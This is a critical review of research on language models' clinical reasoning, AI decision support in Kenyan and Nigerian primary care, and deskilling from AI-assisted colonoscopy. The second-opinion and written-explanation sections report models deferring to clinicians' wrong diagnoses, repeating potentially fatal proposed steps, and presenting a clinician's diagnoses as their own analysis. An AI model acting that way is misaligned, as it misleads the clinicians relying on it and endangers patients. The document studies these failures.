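Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave the test to ten language models and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the study. The 750 questions came from ten sets covering several specialties and countries. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians.

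OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. On several question sets, models equalled or beat the students, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

The models chose extreme ratings too often. In the chest pain example, a model that answered −2 would get the direction right but still lose 60% of the credit. So some of the gap between models and doctors may come from how the models used the scale.

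The models' handling of irrelevant facts is more worrying. In about 30% of the questions, the new fact should not have changed the hypothesis. McCoy reports in The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* that doctors recognised these facts as irrelevant, while models treated them as meaningful about 90% of the time. A model that made this error at that rate but earned full credit on everything else would score 73%, plus any partial credit. In a clinic, the same error could lead to needless tests.

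One possible cause is that models learn from exam questions, in which most facts are relevant to the answer. *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* found a similar weakness in models answering a standard set of exam questions. Adding irrelevant sentences to the questions misled the models, but most of them coped well with medical abbreviations.

PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible when facts are uncertain. In the preprint of McCoy's study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason this way, did worse than GPT-4o, which lacked that training. But o3, also a reasoning model, had the best score of all, so this training cannot be the whole explanation.

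### Final diagnoses and lists of possibilities

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received the facts of each case in stages and answered questions about the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Readers of the manual answer these questions by selecting every option that applies, but the models answered in their own words, and medical students matched their answers to the options.

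In the study, published in *JAMA Network Open*, every model failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis. For final diagnosis, the failure rate ranged from 9% to 39%, according to the abstract quoted by Science-Based Medicine. A press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, states that all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, which does not fit a failure rate of up to 39%.

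An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. This rule is harsh on questions with many options. A model that judges each option correctly 80% of the time will get all eight right on an eight-option question only about 17% of the time. A final diagnosis question normally has one right answer, so the rule lowers scores much less there. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* puts accuracy on differential diagnosis at around 75% when partly right answers earn some credit. Rao and colleagues' own statistical model gives a gap of about 21 percentage points between the two kinds of question, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rates suggest.

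The rule also doesn't distinguish between listing too few diagnoses and listing too many, so the failure rate alone does not support Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. By contrast, allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that graders in Brodeur and colleagues' study gave one point out of two to a plan with more than 30 tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. A model that lists too much can therefore do well under Brodeur and colleagues' rules and fail under Rao and colleagues' rules.

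Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, PrIME-LLM, which is meant to penalise uneven performance. They divided the questions into five categories, and plotted a model's accuracy in each on five evenly spaced axes. The score is the area inside the resulting shape, divided by the area for a perfect model. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the plot, this works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

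The scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than the models' overall accuracy of 81% to 90%. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that plain accuracy obscures important differences, but most of the extra spread comes from squaring. A model with the same accuracy a in every category scores a², so accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 become scores of 0.66 and 0.81. The score also ranks the models almost exactly as accuracy does, with a rank correlation of 0.98, and it depends on the order of the axes. A model with 50% in two categories and 100% in the other three scores 0.65 if the weak categories are adjacent and 0.60 if not.

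The researchers left optional reasoning settings and web search off, so the results are a baseline for these models rather than their best performance. They also tested no clinicians, and they acknowledge that the study cannot show how models compare with people. Marc Succi, who led the study, nonetheless said in *Can AI think like a physician?* (Medical Economics, 2026) that models "still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can". The Boston study, which did test doctors, suggests the opposite, since o1's lead was largest at triage, when information was scarcest.

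### Asking for a second opinion

A doctor who consults a model will often mention a diagnosis they already have in mind. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how this affects the model's answer. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked alone. It was then given the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and suggested next steps, and was told to still do its own analysis.

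When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models' lists included it more often, by 20 percentage points on average. Some of that gain may be copying. When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models found it less often than they had alone, by 5 points on average and 30 points for GPT-4o, though Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Experts had rated some of the clinician's proposed steps as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps in at least one of 20 runs, GPT-5 with high reasoning 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11%.

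In another experiment, the researchers challenged the model's diagnosis, arguing for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. The last column of the table shows how much a doctor learns when the model switches to the doctor's diagnosis, calculated from these results. The calculation assumes that either the doctor or the model is right, and that both are equally likely to be right before the challenge.

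| Model | Gave way when it was wrong | Gave way when it was right | Chance that the doctor is right if the model gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | 26% | 6% | 81% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 64% |

A doctor who persuades GPT-4o to change its diagnosis learns almost nothing, because it would have given way whether the doctor was right or wrong. Agreement from GPT-5 with high reasoning is better evidence, but that model also kept about three-quarters of its wrong diagnoses. Such a model is more useful for a separate opinion than for discussion.

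Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask the model for its diagnoses before giving their own, especially if the model tends to conform. This is sensible but harder to do when the model reads a hospital record that already contains the treating doctor's opinion. In the three models they tested, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident made up for the accuracy lost to a wrong list of diagnoses and kept the benefit of a good one. The statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

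The experiment had no human comparison group. A confident diagnosis may also sway clinicians, and Lopez and colleagues did not measure whether it sways models more.

### Reasoning or pattern matching

Many critics say these failures occur because models only match patterns. Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale, writes in Science-Based Medicine that language models "cannot truly think". Tests that alter familiar questions provide better evidence. In a 2025 study by Bedi and colleagues, every model lost accuracy when the researchers changed the answer options of medical questions. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that some fell from 80% to 42%. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions where a familiar sequence, such as a blood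 thinner causing a brain bleed, suggests a wrong answer that simple deduction would rule out. The models did poorly and were overconfident.

These results show that models rely on familiar patterns more than their exam scores suggest, but not that they do nothing else. Models designed for reasoning lost much less accuracy in Bedi's study, which would be surprising if all the models were only recalling answers. Much of doctors' expertise also consists of matching patterns well. It would be more useful to know how often models and doctors each go wrong when a familiar pattern is misleading, which requires giving the altered questions to doctors as well.

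*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, April 2026) reports evidence in the models' favour, from ten models' diagnoses of 300 patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists reviewed each patient's record and agreed on a diagnosis. Three language models then scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 by how well it matched the specialists' answer. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.36, and the diagnoses that ward doctors had recorded averaged 2.72. The researchers had chosen 161 of the patients because the ward and the models disagreed, but the ward doctors' diagnoses averaged only 2.88 for the other patients.

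The jury also scored the models' explanations. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the diagnosis scores, and the two never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

A correlation between a model's diagnosis and justification scores does not show that it reasoned its way to the diagnosis. A model could copy the diagnosis from the most similar case in its training data and then write a textbook justification. That justification would probably resemble a specialist's only when the diagnosis was right, so the two scores would still rise and fall together.

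The scoring could also have produced much of the correlation. The same jury gave both scores, so one could have influenced the other. According to the description of the method, the jury saw neither the patient's notes nor the specialists' reasoning, so it could not check whether an explanation fitted the patient's facts and may have judged it by whether it led to the right diagnosis.

In the same study, the researchers at first accidentally supplied the written radiology reports as images too small for a person to read. When they reran most of the models with readable reports, all except Claude 4.1 Opus scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28. Most models' diagnoses therefore depended on the text of the reports, although the accident does not show how the models used it.

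### What a written explanation can show

A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, one token at a time. An explanation written after the answer cannot have led to it, while one written first can affect the answer but still leave out something that affected it more. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, models picked up diagnoses from the clinician and presented them as the result of their own analysis.

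*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) treats a score for written reasoning as a judgement of the text, not of the process behind it. Researchers can study the process by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes, as when they swap one patient's X-ray for another's. If a model cites a patient's fever, for example, a researcher can remove the fever from the case and ask again. If the answer stays the same, either the fever did not matter or the other findings were enough without it. Removing those findings too would help to tell which. Asking the model what influenced its answer is less reliable. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often wrongly predicted how a change to the prompt would affect their answers.

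A doctor's explanation can also be incomplete, since illness scripts come to mind mostly without conscious effort. None of these studies compared how faithfully doctors' and models' explanations reflect their reasoning. An explanation is useful if it gives the reader facts to check, but McCoy warns that a model's explanation can also convince a doctor to accept a mistake.

### Which differences from clinicians are established

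Only some of the differences that researchers describe come from studies that tested clinicians.

| Reported weakness of models | Did the study test clinicians? | Some of the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging how much a new fact matters | Yes | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Treating irrelevant facts as meaningful | Yes | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Incomplete or incorrect differential diagnoses | No | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro |
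| Adopting a clinician's stated view | No | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) also cites a study of written cases in which models stuck to an initial diagnosis more than physicians did.

Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. The clearest improvement is in Gemini 3 Pro, which a wrong list of diagnoses barely affected, and newer versions generally beat older ones in Rao and colleagues' study. Progress on the script concordance test is harder to judge, because the best score rose only from about 64% in the preprint to 68% in the published study, and that study tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

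Some of the overconfidence may come from how people set the models up. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that encourages a model to express doubt and ask for missing information. With BODHI, one model asked a suitable clarifying question in 97% of written cases, up from less than 8%, but its developers have not yet tested it with clinicians at work. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (October 2026) indicates that models still have trouble revising a diagnosis as the evidence changes.

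## Whether better advice helps patients: AI Consult in Kenya

Most tests of language models in medicine assess the diagnosis but not what happens to the patient afterwards. Penda Health, which runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model during real visits and followed up with the patients. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes while the patient is still there and warns of likely mistakes.

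Penda's patients usually see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in richer countries. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

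### How AI Consult works

Penda's first version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced it in January 2025. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history or the prescription, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines. A green tick means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to read. A red alert pops up for serious problems. The clinician has to acknowledge it before going on, but can then ignore it.

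In early tests, AI Consult's advice arrived as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, and clinicians found it awkward to take back what they had just said. Penda therefore preferred a fast model to slower ones that reason at length, and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

In one visit, Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

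### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians reviewed the notes of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

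The reviewers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real effect than to create one. A bigger problem is that the reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490), which can make the same care look better. The largest improvement was a 32% fall in history-taking errors, where fuller notes would help most. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

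The tool had little effect until Penda coached clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then had managers and experienced users coach the others, and sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among colleagues who did not see the alerts. Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts, which suggests they were learning from it.

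Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial designed to measure AI Consult's effect on patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments phoned the patients after three and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then judged which patients had a treatment failure, which could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more specialised care, or a safety problem such as a missed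 diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The crude odds of failure were therefore slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). After adjustment, the odds were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

Adjustment can reverse a result when the two groups come from different places. Suppose there are two clinics, and patients at clinic A do worse:

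| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful because most of its patients came from clinic A.

The mix of clinics differed between the two Kenyan groups. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so one clinician with many failures cannot dominate the result. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the gap between the crude and adjusted figures, but the uneven mix of clinics is a likely cause.

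The adjusted figure is the better guide, although an estimate that changes this much with adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. The investigators' estimates also favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public reports the adjusted result, a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure does not show that, before adjustment, slightly more patients had a failure with the tool.

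The panel read the notes of 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run, not counting building and maintaining the software. But the investigators found no clear improvement in most of the practices they checked, including antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs and treatment for high blood pressure.

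### Why patients were not measurably better off

The trial was too small to detect the benefit the earlier study would lead us to expect. If treatment errors caused every failure and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. Detecting this change would take about 130,000 patients under the assumptions the investigators used to plan the trial. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000. The investigators had planned for a much larger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%. They write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but the 2.0% rate without the tool matched their assumption.

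Failures are rare because many of the patients have conditions that clear up without treatment, as Alastair Denniston, another of the investigators, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The reviewers in the 2025 study found treatment errors in around half of visits, so most of these errors probably cause no harm that shows within two weeks.

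Some benefits may take longer to appear. A person who starts treatment for high blood pressure may feel no different after 14 days but avoid a stroke years later. But if the tool had many benefits of this kind, we would expect clinicians using it to diagnose more high blood pressure. Clinicians newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults when they had the tool and 5.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

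The trial may also have counted some good care as failure, because a patient who is rightly refused an antibiotic may be dissatisfied and return within days. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their decision was justified in only 28%. In one case early in the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and it is unclear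 whether the clinician saw them.

The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at mostly the same clinics, so the new random assignment probably put some of the tool's earlier users in the control group. Anything they had learned from the tool would narrow the difference between the groups.

That leaves the possibility that the advice was not good enough. The panel judged it favorably, but only from what clinicians had written down, so neither the model nor the panel could account for a symptom that a clinician had overlooked.

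### A test with physicians in the clinic

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by having a physician examine every patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined the patient, decided on the actual treatment, and rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

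The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a medicine the patient needed, but they included more tests of no clinical use.

The laboratory results were also mixed. After reading the model's comments, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They also added 27 anaemia tests, which raised the number of patients with anaemia who would have been tested from four to five, out of 49. The physicians would have tested only four of the 49, so agreement with them is also an imperfect standard.

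Three academic physicians reviewed 59 of the patients from written records alone, with two reading each record. By their ratings, the model's help reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a fall of only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, and the academics may have been right to give it more weight, since they had more training. The sample is also small, and the researchers had deliberately picked cases with high or changed ratings of harm. Still, we would expect this pattern if the model improved the notes more than the care. The reviewers in both Kenyan studies also worked from notes, so the fall in errors may overstate how much care improved.

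The researchers used a second model, GPT-5, to classify the first model's suggested changes, which averaged 3.8 per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful ones. Giving the first model the physician's description of the patient improved its advice on tests but did not solve the problem.

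AI Consult's advice may be better than the advice tested in the Nigerian study, and that study could not measure patients' recovery because the physicians treated everyone. Treatment failure was rare in Kenya, which is enough to explain the result there. But the Nigerian study is a reason to doubt that a bigger trial would find a large benefit.

### Clinicians with a model and the model alone

The Kenya study did not measure how well the model would do without a clinician. Researchers have made that comparison with written cases, most famously in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In that trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above physicians with or without access to it.

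The trial is now mainly of historical interest. Of the 25 physicians who received GPT-4, 16 had never used it or used it less than once a month. They also had to write their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt used to test GPT-4 alone. Much of the score came from listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which rewards thorough writing. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but this came from three runs on six cases, and its lead over physicians without it had a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 30 percentage points.

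Later studies have found a clearer benefit from access to a model. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, by the same team, tested 92 physicians on decisions about patients' care. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports its scores alongside those from a study by McDuff and colleagues, in which 20 physicians listed possible diagnoses for published case conferences. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease before and after seeing a model's answer and its sources. The model's own score was 87.5%, calculated from the published counts.

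| Study | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Physicians with a model came close to the model's own score in the management trial and fell short of it in the others. In principle, they could have done better than the model. In Chanda and colleagues' study, either the physician or the model was right 94% of the time, so a physician who always knew which to trust would have matched that score. But physicians who were wrong switched to the model's right answer only 64% of the time, and those who were right gave up their answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong. Citations made this worse. Physicians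 who thought a source supported the model's wrong answer abandoned their own right one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The cardiologists who saw EchoNext's scores also did worse than the model alone, though they had no sources to check.

A better way for physicians and AI to work together might close the gap. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, tested a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration that gave either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but the trial did not show that physicians and the model together did better than the model alone.

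Some of the gain in studies like Chanda and colleagues' may come from taking a second look with reference material. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a trial in which 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases and then consulted either a certified AI system or ordinary search tools. Accuracy rose from 22% to 33% with the AI system and from 23% to 35% with search. Physicians took 94 seconds per case with the AI system and 206 seconds with search.

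Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 42 studies by Tretow and colleagues. On average, access to a language model improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 0.22 standard deviations, enough for a typical physician using a model to do better than about 59% of physicians without one. Most of the studies were preprints or used simulated cases.

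## Loss of clinicians' own skill: AI-assisted colonoscopy in Poland

Most trials of medical AI treat a clinician's unaided ability as fixed. Regular use of a model might change it, either because clinicians learn from the model or because they come to depend on it. Researchers call a loss of this ability deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence that deskilling is already happening comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland.

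### Finding adenomas

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The endoscopist mainly looks for adenomas, benign growths that can become cancer, and can usually remove them during the procedure, which prevents them from becoming cancer. Some adenomas are easy to miss because they are tiny or flat, and others sit behind folds, so the endoscopist has to steer the camera around the folds to see them.

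Clinics can't count the adenomas an endoscopist misses, so they track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on which patients an endoscopist sees. In the Polish data, endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger patients.

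Detection software draws a box around anything in the live video that looks like a growth, and the endoscopist decides whether to remove it. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In one of the larger trials that Sánchez reviews, the gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that endoscopists using the software also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. No trial has yet shown that the software prevents deaths from bowel cancer.

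### The fall in Poland

The four centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, done on days when it was off. The same 19 endoscopists did both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

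The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

Whether the software caused the fall is much less certain. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so other changes that winter could be responsible. An important one was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers did not know how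 long each inspection took or why 37% of the patients had been referred.

The AI-assisted colonoscopies add to this doubt, because endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them (186 of 734), which is also below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced. If the software normally helps or makes no difference, this lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Deskilling could explain it only if the endoscopists' loss of skill reduced detection by more than the software increased it.

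Budzyń and colleagues take seriously the possibility that using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it. If it does, many trials of detection software exaggerate its benefit, because they compare the same endoscopists with and without it. In Poland, AI appeared to add 2.9 percentage points to the detection rate when compared with unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than before anyone had used it. A change in patients would produce the same pattern, so these figures are not enough to show whether AI use weakened the endoscopists' skill.

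The fall was also very uneven. The later figures in this table come from subtracting each centre's earlier results from its published totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, in colonoscopies without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

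Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the two centres with the highest starting rates may have fallen furthest because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good run to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could reasonably explain the differences between centres, but not the overall fall. If luck had raised some starting rates, it should have lowered others, and those centres should then have improved, but none did.

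There was no sign that endoscopists missed more of the advanced adenomas, the growths closest to becoming cancer. They found 0.06 of these per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers before the software arrived compared with eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference, but they suggest that most of the missing adenomas were less dangerous.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital put detection software in half of its examination rooms, so the endoscopists worked both with and without it. The study matched patients in the two kinds of room by age, sex, reason for the colonoscopy and how well the bowel had been cleaned, which left 2,356 in each group. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning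 Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference report on the same study, gives a detection rate of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without it.

The researchers kept a running score of the endoscopists' unaided colonoscopies to look for deskilling. A low score meant acceptable performance, and a rising score would have been a warning. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% did better than the acceptable standard. The score for the others stayed between the acceptable and unacceptable limits and showed no clear gain or loss.

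This is reassuring, but endoscopists can also improve with practice over three years, which could hide some harm from the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the study was not randomised and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the software. All 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced, so the editorial is wrong to state that the decline there was greatest among less experienced endoscopists.

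In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East drew a more alarming conclusion from the Japanese data. Endoscopists had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and Henry and East suggested that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura replied that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so an endoscopist would be unlikely to overlook them with or without AI. This argument is persuasive and implies that the patients in the two groups differed despite the matching.

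The letter also reports a higher percentage of high-grade adenomas without AI, 4.6% against 3.0%. These percentages seem to be shares of all the growths found, a total that AI increases by detecting more small ones. The counts were nearly the same in groups of equal size, 79 without AI and 72 with it.

### Taking the software away in Norway

In a newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm, because this measure does not require a laboratory result.

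| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven endoscopists with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six endoscopists with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study rules out a large lasting loss but not a moderate one.

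The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade after endoscopists stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. If the adenomas the Polish endoscopists missed were mostly tiny, a count of growths of 5 mm or more would not have included them.

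Together, the three studies suggest that AI is unlikely to cause a lasting loss of skill in experienced endoscopists, at least over the periods studied. Their skill could still decline temporarily while they use the software. A much better test would randomise endoscopists, and not just colonoscopies, to work with or without AI for a year.

### Lost effort and lost skill

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Endoscopists who wait for the software to mark a growth may also explore less with the camera, and the software cannot mark a growth that never comes into view. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a Japanese randomised trial in which prompts to look towards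 the edge of the screen raised the detection rate without making inspections longer. Where endoscopists look therefore affects detection, but the trial did not test whether detection software narrows their search.

If endoscopists were only putting less effort into searching, their performance should recover soon after they stop using the software, whereas a lost skill would take longer to regain. The Norwegian results suggest that any real decline in Poland was due to reduced effort.

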